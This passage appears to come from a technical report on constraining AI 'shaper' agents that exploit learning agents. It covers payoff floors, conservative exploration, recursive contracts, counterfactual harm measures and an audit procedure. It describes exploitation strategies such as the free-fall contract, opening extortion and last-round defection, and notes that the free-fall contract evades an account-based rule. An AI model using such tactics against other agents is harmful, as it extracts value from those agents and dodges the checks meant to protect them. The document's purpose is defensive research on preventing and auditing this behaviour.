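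To keep the buyer honest, the mechanism must make it indifferent to the size of its balance, so a larger withdrawal must come with a sale that is better for the buyer by the same amount on average. In one of the paper's examples, there are two items, and the chance that the buyer values an item at $v$ or more is $1/v$, up to some maximum. Suppose the maximum is 100 and the buyer values the first item at 3. It buys at a price of 1, gains 2 and deposits 2. In the next period, the seller takes the 2 and cuts the price of the second item from 100 to about 13.5. That discount is worth exactly 2 to the buyer on average, but the buyer values the item at the reduced price or more only about 7 per cent of the time. Otherwise it doesn't buy the second item and finishes with 0. A seller that ignores history earns at most 2 in this example, and the advantage of using the account grows without limit as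 the maximum value rises.

A buyer that draws a low second value has a remaining payoff of −2, which violates the onward floor. Mirrokni and colleagues show that the seller can always prevent this by charging earlier. In this example, it would charge 3 for the first item and make no withdrawal, so the total payment stays the same and neither period ends in a loss.

Rescheduling works because the buyer considers the whole sequence, but a mean-based learner reacts to when the money arrives. If the free-fall principal paid its average of 1/3 every round, instead of 2/3 and then nothing, the learner would never take action 3.

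The device also requires known distributions of values, honest reports and the ability to charge money, and many shapers have none of these. The part that carries over is the ledger. Mirrokni, Paes Leme and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal Dynamic Auctions are Virtual Welfare Maximizers*, reduce the rule for it to one line, in which $u_t$ is the buyer's payoff in the period after any withdrawal:

$$0\le \text{bal}_{t+1}\le \text{bal}_t+u_t$$

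When each buyer has its own account, one buyer's surplus can't offset another's loss. A trainer could likewise keep an account for each learner and forbid any move that might overdraw it. This would not stop the free-fall principal, because it withdraws exactly the surplus it has let the learner build up and so never overdraws the account.

### Conservative exploration

A shaper that is still learning has to track the learner's past gains and losses, and also judge whether its next experiment could leave the learner worse off overall. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) solves this problem for a single agent that already has an acceptable baseline policy and is trying to improve on it. At every point in learning, the expected total reward of the policies used so far must be at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of what the baseline would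 have earned.

The simplest version uses episodes of fixed length. Let $V_0$ be the baseline's expected reward per episode and $M_k$ the budget before episode $k$. The budget starts at zero.

1. The agent uses its data to pick the policy that could plausibly be best.
2. It calculates a pessimistic estimate $\underline v_k$ of what that policy would earn.
3. If $M_k+\underline v_k-(1-\alpha)V_0\ge 0$, it runs the new policy. Otherwise it runs the baseline, and $\underline v_k$ becomes $V_0$.
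4. It updates the budget:

$$M_{k+1}=M_k+\underline v_k-(1-\alpha)V_0$$

Suppose the baseline earns 10 per episode and $\alpha=0.1$, so the floor is an average of 9 per episode. Each baseline episode adds 1 to the budget. A new policy with a pessimistic estimate of 4 could fall 5 short of the floor, so the agent has to run the baseline five times before trying it. If $\alpha$ were zero, running the baseline would add nothing to the budget, and the agent could try only policies it was already sure matched the baseline.

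Garcelon and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the condition holds at every step. The reward lost relative to the best policy grows like $\sqrt T$, as it does without the constraint. They tested the method on a stock-ordering problem of 70,000 steps, averaging over 100 runs. The conservative agent always met the condition, while the unconstrained version often broke it during the first 15,000 steps.

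The guarantee covers expected rewards given the policies used, not the rewards the learner actually receives. No algorithm could guarantee the rewards received, because even the best policy can have a run of bad luck. Allowing for luck would require a tolerance that grows like $\sqrt t$.

To turn this into a floor that holds throughout learning, a trainer would calculate the budget from the learner's payoff while the shaper keeps maximising its own. There appears to be no published test of that combination. The main obstacle is that returning to the baseline policy may stop being safe. Garcelon and colleagues point out that doing so may not rebuild the budget at once, because the agent may now be in a worse state than the baseline would have reached. They assume that no state is a permanent trap. A learner in Chicken that has settled on always swerving may never recover, even if the shaper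 switches to $\pi_0$. Starting every episode with a fresh learner avoids the trap, but the budget then allows gains for one learner to offset harm to another.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, impose a stricter condition. With high probability, every single episode must have an expected reward of at least $V_0-\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is the tolerable loss. Saved surplus is useless under this rule, so the agent blends the two policies instead. With a baseline worth 10, a new policy worth at least 4 and a $\kappa$ of 1, it could toss a weighted coin before each episode and run the new policy with probability 1/6, since

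$$\tfrac56\cdot 10+\tfrac16\cdot 4=9$$

Their main algorithm, StepMix, mixes the policies' action probabilities at each step, and a second, EpsMix, uses randomisation. Both lose reward at the same leading rate as an unconstrained learner, with an added term proportional to $1/\kappa^2$, so halving the tolerable loss quadruples that term. The floor still applies to expected reward, so individual episodes can fall below it. In the coin example, one episode in six is worth only 4.

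An episode-by-episode floor of 0 would block the unpaid half of the free-fall contract, and the running version would let it through.

### Recursive contracts

An onward floor is harder to train for because it requires the shaper to keep promises about future play. Suppose another partner offers the learner 30 in total if it switches now. To meet the onward floor, the shaper has to plan future play that is worth at least 30 to the learner. A day later, the offer has expired. If the shaper then chose its best policy afresh, it would drop the plan and leave the learner worse off than if it had switched.

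Ordinary dynamic programming makes this mistake because it finds the best continuation from the current state alone. Tracking the entire history avoids the mistake, but the number of histories grows exponentially. With two states and two actions, there are over a million histories after ten rounds, each with its own constraint. Zhang and Conitzer prove that for long horizons it is NP-hard even to guarantee slightly more than 7/8 of the principal's best payoff.

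Marcet and Marimon (2019), in *Recursive Contracts*, compress the promises into an additional state variable. Let $\lambda_t\ge0$ be the Lagrange multiplier on the onward floor in period $t$, and $\beta$ the discount factor. Each floor covers all later periods, so the learner's payoff in period $t$ appears in the floors for periods $0$ to $t$. Collecting those terms turns the Lagrangian into

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_t\beta^t\big[u_S^t+\mu_{t+1}u_L^t-\lambda_t w\big],\qquad \mu_{t+1}=\mu_t+\lambda_t$$

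where $w$ is the value of the outside option and $\mu_t$ is the weight on the learner that the shaper carries into period $t$. The shaper starts with $\mu_0=0$ and repeats three steps:

1. It checks whether the onward floor binds, given the current state and weight.
2. If it binds, the shaper adds the multiplier $\lambda_t$ to the weight. If not, the weight stays the same.
3. It acts to maximise its own payoff plus the new weight times the learner's, taking later periods into account.

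In the example, the outside offer might raise the weight from 0.5 to 0.7. The weight stays at 0.7 after the offer expires, so the shaper can keep its promise without remembering the offer that led to it. This weight changes within a single relationship and never falls, whereas the multiplier in ordinary constrained training changes between trials and falls when the constraint is slack.

The method requires a shaper that can commit to its future conduct and a trainer that knows the learner's outside option at each date. It also requires a well-behaved problem. Shen, Kübler and Zhou (2026), in *Recursive contracts in non-convex environments*, show what goes wrong otherwise. In their example, a principal pays $c_1$ and $c_2$, each between 0 and 1, to an agent that likes risk. The agent takes part only if $c_1^2+\beta c_2^2\ge 0.8$. With $\beta=0.95$, the expected cost to the principal depends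 on what it can leave to chance:

| Payments | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Both definite | 0.894 |
| Only the second random | 0.842 |
| Both random | 0.800 |

A recursion that puts the multiplier first gives a cost of 0.800, which is the cost when both payments are random. The principal then pays 1 in the first period with probability 0.8, and otherwise the agent gets nothing at all. Shen and colleagues also give a modified recursion that keeps the current payment definite, which gives a cost of 0.842. Shaping problems are rarely well behaved, so a trainer who uses this method may get an onward floor that holds only on average over a lottery.

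Promises of later rewards also motivate a learner less than they motivate an employee. An employee works harder today for a bonus next year, but a learner that responds only to past payoffs doesn't react until the bonus arrives. The shaper therefore has to deliver the promised reward without getting the usual extra effort beforehand.

### Does cooperation need temporary punishment?

A floor that applies throughout learning might prevent the pressure that teaches learners to cooperate. The best evidence for this comes from Weis and colleagues' in-context learners, whose mutual extortion led to cooperation. Mutual cooperation gave each player 1 per round and mutual defection gave 0, while a lone defector got 2 and the cooperator got −1. In the main experiment, each agent played half of its 100-round episodes against another learning agent and half against randomly drawn fixed strategies. Early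 in training, the learning agents tried to extort each other at the start of an episode, and cooperation increased afterwards. By the end of training, they cooperated.

The effect disappeared when agents trained only against each other, and also when they were told which opponent they faced. In either case, the agents ended in mutual defection. They did not have to work out their opponent's strategy during play, which is the adaptation that extortion exploits.

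Weis and colleagues did not impose a floor, but their payoffs show what each one would have blocked. Take mutual defection as the baseline, since agents without this pressure ended there. Suppose one agent defects for the first 10 rounds while its partner cooperates, and both then cooperate for 90 rounds. The partner falls to −10 and finishes at 80:

- The total floor holds easily.
- The running floor fails from the first round and recovers only at round 20.
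- The onward floor holds throughout, because the payoff to come is always positive until the episode ends.

If the agent also defected in the last five rounds against a partner that was still cooperating, the partner would finish at 70. The onward floor would then fail near the end, although the total floor would still hold.

The running floor is therefore the one that conflicts with opening extortion, though it still allows some punishment. Tit-for-tat punishes every defection, yet its partner's running total never drops below the mutual-defection baseline. The partner gets −1 only when it returns to cooperation after a spell of defecting, and the first defection of that spell had already earned it 2. A learner extorted at the start has no such earlier gain to offset its loss.

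The baseline's level matters more here than its date. If the baseline were mutual cooperation, at 1 per round, a period of mutual defection would put the partner below it, and the partner could catch up only by exploiting the other agent. Even the total floor would then rule out most punishment.

A trainer who wants to allow some early pressure can give the running floor a credit limit:

$$\mathbb{E}[X_t]\ge -C\quad\text{at every date }t$$

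With $C=10$, the opening in the example is just permissible. The limit matters because the promised cooperation may not come. When Weis and colleagues repeated the mutual-extortion stage with a standard training algorithm, agents moved toward cooperation at first, but some runs later collapsed into mutual defection. A partner that had lost 10 points at the start of such a run would never get them back.

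The experiments also don't show that extortion is necessary. They cover one small game, and LOLA agents reached cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma by learning tit-for-tat. The objection is a good reason to set a credit limit, but it gives little reason to abandon the running floor.

### When the shaper doesn't know the end date

Free fall and last-round defection both depend on timing. If the interaction could stop at any date, requiring a total floor to hold for every possible end date is the same as requiring a running floor. Uncertainty about the end also gives the shaper less reason to save its exploitation for last.

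Guruganesh and colleagues' theorem on uncertain end dates applies here. For any given percentage, if the range of possible end dates is wide enough, the principal can't guarantee beating its best fixed contract by that percentage, even if it randomises. Conversely, they prove that for any given $\gamma$, if the relationship will last between $T$ and $\gamma T$ rounds and $T$ is large enough, the principal can still guarantee some gain. The learner doesn't need to know the end date to keep its regret low.

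The three-action contract shows how the gain fades. Let the principal complete its free fall by round $T$, in case the relationship ends there, and then pay slightly more than 1/3 per success for as long as it continues. If it lasts $\gamma T$ rounds, the principal averages

$$\frac1\gamma\Big(\frac5{12}+\frac{\gamma-1}{3}\Big)=\frac13+\frac1{12\gamma}$$

The gain over a fixed contract is 25 per cent if the relationship ends at $T$, 12.5 per cent if it lasts twice as long and 2.5 per cent if it lasts ten times as long. A principal that kept paying nothing after round $T$ would do worse, because the learner would stop working. Its total earnings would fall below those from the fixed contract once the relationship had lasted a quarter longer than planned.

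Trainers can easily create this uncertainty by drawing the length of each trial at random from a wide range. They also have to remove other clues to how many rounds have been played. For example, the ShapeLLM shaper had a running count of every joint outcome since the trial began, and those counts add up to the number of rounds played.

A learner still needs a floor when the end date is hidden. The theorem compares the principal with its own best fixed contract, which may leave the learner with nothing. The theorem also covers only contracts, and some shapers don't rely on a final phase. M-FOS, for example, kept its learner oscillating between cooperation and defection, and could repeat that cycle for as long as the game went on.

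## Telling average guarantees from individual ones

A floor that holds at every date can still leave some learners worse off, because $U_L(\pi_S)$ and $U_L(\pi_0)$ are averages. They average over chance within one learner's history, over different learners and, if the developer doesn't know how the learner learns, over guesses about its type. The average gain is 1/3 of a point in every row below, so an average floor treats the rows alike:

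| What the average covers | Example | Who ends up worse off |
|---|---|---|
| Chance within one history | Each learner gains 1 in two runs out of three and loses 1 in the other | Any learner that has an unlucky run |
| Different learners | Two thirds of learners always gain 1 and a third always lose 1 | The same third every time |
| Uncertainty about type | The developer thinks it twice as likely that every learner gains 1 as that every learner loses 1 | Everybody, if the less likely guess is true |

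Repetition helps only in the first row, where a learner's luck evens out over many runs.

Using a minimum instead of an average protects against some of these losses. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues propose two such rewards. The first uses the lowest value among all the value functions that others might have, which guards against guessing the wrong one. The second averages over guesses about each agent's payoffs and then uses the average of the worst-off agent, which guards against neglecting a minority. Both rewards depend on how much others end up with, not on how much they lose. A shaper that takes a point from a learner with 3 to raise another from 1 to 2 scores well on the second reward, although the first learner is worse off than it would have been without the shaper.

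### Counterfactual harm

An individual guarantee needs a measure of what each party lost. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, define the harm of an action $a$ by comparison with a default action $\bar a$, after observing the outcome $y$ in a context $x$ that the action could not affect:

$$h(a,x,y)=\int P(Y_{\bar a}=y^*\mid a,x,y)\,\max\{0,\ U(\bar a,x,y^*)-U(a,x,y)\}\,dy^*$$

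Here $U$ is the utility of the affected person and $y^*$ is an outcome that the default might have produced. The formula averages the person's losses relative to each alternative outcome, weighted by how likely that outcome would have been for them, given what actually happened to them. Cases in which the person gained count as zero. The benefit $b$ is the same expression with the two utilities swapped.

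For a shaper, the natural default is $\pi_0$. Let $Y_S$ be a particular learner's average payoff with the shaper and $Y_0$ what the same learner would have earned under $\pi_0$ with the same luck. Expected harm and benefit are then

$$H=\mathbb E[\max(0,\,Y_0-Y_S)],\qquad B=\mathbb E[\max(0,\,Y_S-Y_0)]$$

For each learner, the benefit minus the harm is just $Y_S-Y_0$. Taking averages gives the theorem of Richens and colleagues that the change in expected utility equals expected benefit minus expected harm:

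$$U_L(\pi_S)-U_L(\pi_0)=B-H$$

With no tolerance, the average floor requires only $B\ge H$. It permits any amount of harm as long as there is at least as much benefit, even if the benefit goes to somebody else.

The paper's main example is a disease that half of untreated patients survive. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the others, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent through an allergic reaction. Half of those it kills would have recovered untreated.

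| | Recovery rate | Expected benefit | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 0.3 | 0 |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 0.4 | 0.1 |

An agent that maximises recovery has no reason to prefer treatment 1, although most doctors would.

The same thing happens in Chicken. Unshaped learners end with about 3 or about 1, in equal numbers. Suppose a shaper teaches every learner to take turns at going straight, so that each averages 2. The average floor holds exactly, yet the half that would have earned 3 lose a point each:

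$$H=\tfrac12\times1=\tfrac12,\qquad B=\tfrac12\times1=\tfrac12$$

Another shaper could leave 3 to the learners that would have earned 3 and 1 to the others. The average is again 2, but no learner is harmed. Richens and colleagues call an action strictly harmful if some alternative causes less harm and has at least as much expected utility, so taking turns is strictly harmful. They also prove that, under mild conditions, any objective that depends only on actions and outcomes will favour strictly harmful actions after some change in the outcome probabilities, even if the agent retrains. An average floor also depends only on actions and outcomes, so it can't rule out needless harm in general.

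### Why outcome frequencies are not enough

Now suppose that shaped learners also end evenly split between 3 and 1. Let $p$ be the share of learners that would have earned 3 but get 1:

| | Gets 3 when shaped | Gets 1 when shaped |
|---|---|---|
| Would have earned 3 | $\tfrac12-p$ | $p$ |
| Would have earned 1 | $p$ | $\tfrac12-p$ |

Every row and column adds up to 1/2 whatever $p$ is, so the observed frequencies are compatible with harm to nobody, to half of the learners, or to any share in between. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, gives the same example with two versions of a website that each get half their users to click. A randomised experiment reveals the distribution of outcomes in each group. It doesn't reveal which outcome in one group belongs with which outcome in the other, as *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) explains, and enlarging the experiment doesn't change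 that.

Kallus proves that the harmed share is identifiable only if the outcome doesn't vary, in one of the two groups, among individuals with the same observable characteristics. ShapeLLM's Chicken result nearly meets this condition. Almost all shaped learners got 1, so the harmed share must be about half.

In other cases, something has to connect the two histories of the same learner. A causal model can do this by separating the learner's mechanism from its luck. Buesing, Weber and colleagues (2018), in *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda*, set out the procedure for reinforcement learning, which for a shaped learner would be:

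1. Infer which starting parameters and random draws could have produced the recorded history.
2. Put $\pi_0$ in the shaper's place and keep those parameters and draws.
3. Run the learner's updates again and compare the payoffs.

Buesing and colleagues applied it to a box-pushing puzzle, which has simple, fixed rules. A learner's update rule is harder to model, and a model that predicts every average correctly may still be wrong about how the same learner would do with and without the stronger agent. Richens and colleagues construct causal models that have the same outcome statistics but different amounts of harm. Even the harm of 0.1 for treatment 2 depends on their assumption that the allergy is unrelated to a patient's chance of recovering untreated. If the allergy affected only patients who would have died anyway, the recovery rate would be the same but the harm would be zero.

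Simulation is the main exception, because a twin learner can replay the same random draws. If each shaped run in the evenly split example were instead paired with an independent unshaped run, a quarter of the learners would look harmed even if shaping had changed nothing. Half would get 3 in the unshaped run, and half of those would get 1 in the shaped run. Mismatched draws don't bias the average difference between twins, as Surio and colleagues proved, but they do distort the share who look harmed, so the experimenter must decide in advance which draws should match across the two runs.

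### Bounds without a causal model

Frequencies still limit how many learners can have lost. If outcomes are either high or low, let $m_0$ and $m_S$ be the shares of unshaped and shaped learners with the high one. Then

$$\max(0,\,m_0-m_S)\ \le\ P(Y_S<Y_0)\ \le\ \min(m_0,\,1-m_S)$$

Kallus shows that these bounds are sharp, which means that no narrower range follows from the same data. They become tighter when the analyst computes them separately for recognisable groups and averages the results. Suppose that 90 per cent of one half of the learners would earn 3 unshaped, that only 10 per cent of the other half would, and that shaping leaves both halves evenly split:

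| | High outcome unshaped | High outcome shaped | Share harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 90% | 50% | 40–50% |
| Second half | 10% | 50% | 0–10% |
| All, using the groups | 50% | 50% | 20–30% |
| All, ignoring the groups | 50% | 50% | 0–50% |

Starting policies can supply such groups, since they largely decided who went straight in Garcia Segura and colleagues' control experiment.

For payoffs that can take any value, sharp bounds come from the two distributions:

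$$\sup_y\big[P(Y_S<y)-P(Y_0\le y)\big]\ \le\ P(Y_S<Y_0)\ \le\ 1+\inf_y\big[P(Y_S<y)-P(Y_0\le y)\big]$$

Statisticians call these Makarov bounds. They are often wide, and an alternative is to assume a form for the dependence between the two payoffs. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, derive the harmed share when both payoffs are normally distributed with correlation $\rho$. If shaping raises the mean by 0.5 and both standard deviations are 1, the share is

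$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{-0.5}{\sqrt{2-2\rho}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. This gives 36 per cent for $\rho=0$, 21 per cent for $\rho=0.8$ and 6 per cent for $\rho=0.95$. The data do not determine $\rho$, so Li and colleagues recommend reporting results over a plausible range.

Comparing group averages is simpler and catches some harm, but it can't show that no one is harmed, because some members' gains can offset others' losses. According to Kallus, the average effect on the worst-affected groups gives an upper bound on the average effect on the worst-affected individuals, but group averages alone give no lower bound.

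### Stronger requirements and their cost

In Chicken, the two players' payoffs add up to 4 in every round without a collision. If the shaper can lead a learner to any pattern of play that avoids collisions, then, ignoring payoffs before play settles into that pattern, the shaper earns 4 minus what the learner earns. With no floor on the learner's payoff, the shaper earns 3, while a naive learner in its place averages 2.

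The table gives the shaper's payoff under several requirements, with zero tolerance unless stated otherwise. $D=Y_S-Y_0$ is the change in a learner's payoff. The third column is for a shaper that knows which learners would have earned 3, and the last is for one that must treat all learners alike, though it may randomize.

| Requirement | Formula | Shaper knows the baselines | Shaper treats all alike |
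|---|---|---|---|
| Average floor | $\mathbb E[D]\ge0$ | 2 | 2 |
| At most a tenth fall short | $P(D<0)\le0.1$ | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Worst-affected tenth lose at most 0.5 on average | $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}(D)\ge-0.5$ | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| Penalty on expected harm, weight 1.5 | maximise $U_S-1.5H$ | 2 | 3 |
| Floor in every outcome | $D\ge0$ always | 2 | 1 |

**Probability of shortfall.** This limit restricts how many learners fall short, regardless of how much they lose, so a shaper that leaves a learner below its baseline may as well take everything it can. If the shaper knows the baselines, it takes 2 points from a tenth of the learners and leaves the others at their baselines. If it doesn't, it has to leave 80 per cent of learners with 3 points each. Half of the other 20 per cent would have earned 3, so a tenth of all learners fall short.

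**Average of the worst cases.** CVaR stands for conditional value at risk. It averages $D$ over the worst-affected share $\alpha$ of learners:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(D)=\sup_{\beta}\Big\{\beta+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb E\big[\min(D-\beta,\,0)\big]\Big\}$$

*Treatment Effect Risk* (2022) applies this measure to the effects of a policy on individuals. In Chicken, using the measure makes the shaper spread the losses evenly. A shaper that knows the baselines takes 0.5 from every learner that would have earned 3, and a shaper that doesn't know them leaves every learner with 2.5.

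Neither limit guarantees the average floor. When the shaper knows the baselines, learners average 1.8 under the first limit and 1.75 under the second, both below the baseline of 2. A developer should therefore impose these limits in addition to the average floor, which would lower the shaper's payoff to 2.

**Penalty on expected harm.** Richens and colleagues subtract $\lambda h$ from the utility of the person the agent serves. A shaper has its own payoff, so the corresponding objective is $U_S-\lambda H$. Each point it takes from a learner that would have earned 3 adds 1 to its payoff and $\lambda$ to the penalty, so a shaper that knows the baselines stops taking these points when $\lambda$ exceeds 1. If it has to treat everyone alike, only half of the points it takes count as harm, so it still takes everything at $\lambda=1.5$ and stops only when $\lambda$ exceeds 2. As with a fixed weight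 on the learner's payoff, the developer would have to adjust $\lambda$ until $H$ met a stated limit.

If the shaper knows the baselines, guaranteeing the **floor in every outcome** lowers its earnings no more than guaranteeing it on average. If it doesn't know them, it has to leave every learner 3, and it earns less than a naive learner would in its place. A shaper that can let $\pi_0$ play the whole trial in its place avoids this problem. Each learner then gets its own baseline without anyone having to know it, and the shaper earns 2 on average.

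A developer who knows only outcome frequencies can replace the harmed share with its upper bound, as Richens and colleagues recommend for harm in general. In Chicken, keeping this bound, $\min(m_0,1-m_S)$, at or below 0.1 means giving at least 90 per cent of learners a payoff of 3, so the shaper earns 1.2.

The penalty always has a solution, but whether the other requirements can be met depends on the game. The two limits can't be met in a game where, whatever the shaper does, too many learners fall short or the worst-affected tenth lose too much. A floor in every outcome can reject a shaper that helps nearly everyone. In the stag hunt, nine in ten unshaped runs ended with both players hunting hare, but the remaining tenth ended near 4, and shaped learners averaged 3.96. A loss of about 0.04 in one run out of ten breaks the floor unless it includes a tolerance. Without shared luck, even $\pi_0$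 can break the floor, because a quarter of learners in Chicken would do worse in a second run with the same partner than in the first.

In one respect, Chicken without collisions also exaggerates how much must be given up to avoid harm, because the shaper loses whatever the learner keeps. In other settings, avoiding harm may require giving up little. In a small example from Li and colleagues, four patients have two treatment decisions each. Surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but is worse than medication in half of the cases. Using surgery only the first time gives 29 and halves the harm rate. Using a dose model of the drug aripiprazole, Richens and colleagues calculated that a lower dose could cut expected harm by 90 per cent while reducing the treatment effect by only 2 per cent. That result depends on the model's assumptions about how the same patient would have fared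 without the drug.

The penalty that Li and colleagues use for sequential decisions would need to be changed to apply to a shaper. It compares the immediate outcomes of two actions in the same state, but a shaper can do most of its damage by changing the learner's later habits. The comparison has to cover everything from first contact onward, as it does for $Y_S$ and $Y_0$.

### Compensation and single encounters

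A shaper that leaves some learners worse off can compensate them from its own payoff. In Chicken, the turn-taking shaper would have to give one point per round to each learner that would have earned 3 without it. That applies to half of the learners, so the shaper's average payoff would fall from 2 to 1.5. If it can't tell which learners lost, it has to give every learner a point per round, which lowers its payoff to 1.

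The average floor ensures only that such payments would be affordable. If $B\ge H$, those who gained could cover the others' losses and be no worse off themselves, but the floor doesn't require anyone to pay. A developer who relies on compensation should count it in $Y_S$ only once the learner has received it.

A shaper that causes a loss should also get no credit when another partner makes up for it. In one example, a thief steals some money from Bob, whose colleague then gives him the same amount. Bob ends up no poorer, but Richens and colleagues still attribute the full loss to the thief, because one party's kindness shouldn't cancel another's harm.

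Without compensation, a guarantee about the average protects an individual learner only if the learner has enough chances for its luck to even out. Suppose a learner enters separate relationships with the turn-taking shaper, and chance alone decides each time whether it would otherwise have earned 3 or 1 per round. The probability that its average falls more than 0.5 per round below its baseline is 50 per cent after one relationship, about 5 per cent after ten and practically zero after a hundred. But if its starting policy would have earned it 3 every time, it loses a point per round in every relationship.

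For a learner that interacts only once, an average guarantee is acceptable only if nobody can tell beforehand who will lose by it. Such a learner has a baseline of 3 or 1 and gets 2 from taking turns. If its baseline is unpredictable, taking turns works as insurance, because it removes the risk and leaves the expected payoff the same. A cautious learner would accept this beforehand, even though half of those who accept will turn out to have lost by it. But if the starting policy already reveals which learners would have earned 3, those learners give up 1 for protection against a risk they don't face.

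### Objections to counterfactual harm

Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, argue that minimising the probability of harm can produce circular rankings. They imagine three ways of handling latent tuberculosis, with outcomes ranked from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects):

| Option | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 for a sixth of patients, 4 for the others |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half, 5 for half |
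| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five sixths, 6 for the others |

At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on no treatment, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. Yet at least two thirds do better on no treatment than on weak antibiotics. A developer who replaced one shaper with another whenever more learners gained than lost could likewise end up with a shaper that leaves most learners below their original baseline.

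The circle arises from counting how many learners are harmed and from changing the baseline at each step. If every shaper is compared with the same $\pi_0$ and losses are weighted by size, each shaper has a single value of $H$, and ranking shapers by that value can't produce a circle. The example is a good reason to avoid a rule based only on the number of learners harmed, but it isn't an objection to using expected harm against a fixed baseline.

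Sawant and Stensrud also object that individual harm depends on assumptions that no experiment can test. They prefer to call a treatment harmful when it lowers expected utility, which they term interventionist harm. For a shaper, this amounts to the average floor, applied to each recognisable group if necessary. The bounds on individual harm give their view some support. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) treats harm as established by data only if the sharp lower bound on that harm is above zero. With two possible outcomes and a randomised experiment, Kallus's lower bound is above zero exactly when some observable group does worse on average, so group averages would also have revealed the harm.

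This objection is strong for learners who are people but much weaker for programs, because a developer can replay a program's history with the same random draws. Even for people, it is useful to know that up to half may have ended up worse off, since an average effect of zero would otherwise look harmless.

Other objections concern the default action. If Alice doesn't give Bob a set of golf clubs, he is worse off than if she had, but few would say she harmed him. Richens and colleagues reply that the default here is to give nothing. If Alice is a shop assistant and Bob has already paid, the default is to hand over the clubs, so keeping them harms him. Similarly, a shaper that doesn't lead learners to the stag harms them only if $\pi_0$ would have led them there. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern proposed a rival definition that compares the outcome with those of every other action the agent might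 have taken, provided the person ends below a set threshold. Richens and colleagues object that this counts treatment 1 as harmful, because some patients who die after it would have survived on treatment 2. With a threshold of 3, the rival definition would count every Chicken learner who ends below 3 as harmed, since the shaper could always have swerved.

The hardest cases involve a second wrongdoer. If Alice robs Bob just before Eve would have done so, he is no worse off than if Alice had left him alone. Richens and colleagues use direct harm here, which holds Eve's behaviour as it actually was and so compares the theft with no theft at all. In another case, Alice shoots Bob to spare him death by torture at Eve's hands, and they use total harm, which includes what Eve would have done. They acknowledge that this case has the same causal structure as one in which Alice steals a dollar from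 Bob and thereby stops Eve from stealing two, where they use direct harm. The mathematics therefore doesn't determine which measure to use. If a second shaper is waiting to exploit the same learner, total harm lets the first shaper take as much as the second would have taken, and direct harm does not. The developer has to settle this when choosing $\pi_0$, by stating whether the second shaper is present in the no-influence history.

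## Testing a trained shaper against the floor

A developer's figures are weak evidence that a shaper meets the floor, because training has fitted the shaper to the developer's learners and baseline estimate. An outside auditor needs to test a fixed shaper on learners it wasn't trained with. The ShapeLLM robustness tests don't show how a shaper would do in such an audit, because Garcia Segura and colleagues trained a new shaper for each kind of learner.

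### The audit procedure

1. **Fix the terms.** Before any runs, the auditor writes down the no-influence policy $\pi_0$, the learner's payoff, the period it covers, the tolerance $\varepsilon$, the groups to report and the rule for passing.
2. **Freeze the shaper.** The developer hands over the parameters, the prompts and the code that manages memory, and changes nothing afterwards. The shaper keeps its memory between episodes, which is part of how it plays, but the auditor clears it before each new learner.
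3. **Draw fresh learners.** The auditor combines several learning algorithms, starting policies and trial lengths. Some should match the shaper's training and others should be new to it. The developer doesn't see the list.
4. **Pair each learner with an unshaped control.** For a program, this is a twin learner. For people, it is a similar person or community that the auditor assigns at random to a partner following $\pi_0$.
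5. **Measure true payoffs.** The auditor records what each learner earns in every round, and for a stated period after the shaper has left.
6. **Report three things.** These are the mean shortfall with its margin of error, the distribution of shortfalls across learners, and the result for the worst-off group.

Step 3 includes familiar learners because a test with only unfamiliar ones could miss the harm. A shaper that has learned to exploit one algorithm may have no effect on another.

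Let $\hat d$ be the average over all pairs of the control's payoff minus the shaped learner's, and let $m$ be the margin of error. The shaper passes if $\hat d+m\le\varepsilon$ and fails if $\hat d-m>\varepsilon$. Otherwise the result is undecided, so nobody can pass just by running a small audit. If the developer retrains a shaper that failed, the next audit needs new learners, because the old results have become training data.

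### How many learners the audit needs

Hoeffding's inequality gives a sample size that holds whatever the distribution of payoffs. For $n$ independent learners whose payoffs span $R$ units, the chance that their average is off by $t$ or more in a given direction is at most $e^{-2nt^2/R^2}$. Setting this to 5 per cent, with a span of 4 and an error of 0.1, gives

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{R^2\ln(1/0.05)}{2t^2}=\frac{16\times 2.996}{0.02}\approx 2{,}400$$

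The sample size is the number of learners, because the rounds or games that one learner plays are not independent. The ShapeLLM result in the prisoner's dilemma therefore rests on five observations, one per training run. With so few, Hoeffding's margin is 2.2 points, more than twice the measured shortfall of 0.90. The margin is this wide because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, in which half of the learners earn 0 and half earn 4. The five runs hardly differed, so the evidence for the shortfall is still good.

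Most of the possible saving comes from using the variance. Bernstein's inequality uses both the variance and the span, while the usual normal approximation uses only the variance. The table gives the number of pairs needed to estimate the shortfall to within 0.1 when payoffs have variance 1 in each group. With shared seeds, the correlation between a learner and its twin is 0.8.

| Method | Independent seeds | Shared seeds |
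|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 4,800 | 9,600 |
| Bernstein, variance estimated from the same data | 2,700 | 1,300 |
| Bernstein, variance known | 1,280 | 400 |
| Normal approximation | 540 | 110 |

Pairing makes the figure from Hoeffding's inequality worse, because the difference between two payoffs can range from −4 to 4 and the inequality also covers the case where the twins' payoffs move in opposite directions. Pairing helps only when the auditor can use the smaller variance it produces.

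The normal approximation uses few resources but can miss rare, large losses. If one learner in fifty loses 4 points and the others lose nothing, the mean shortfall is 0.08. A sample of 110 pairs has an 11 per cent chance of including no such learner, and the measured variance would then be zero.

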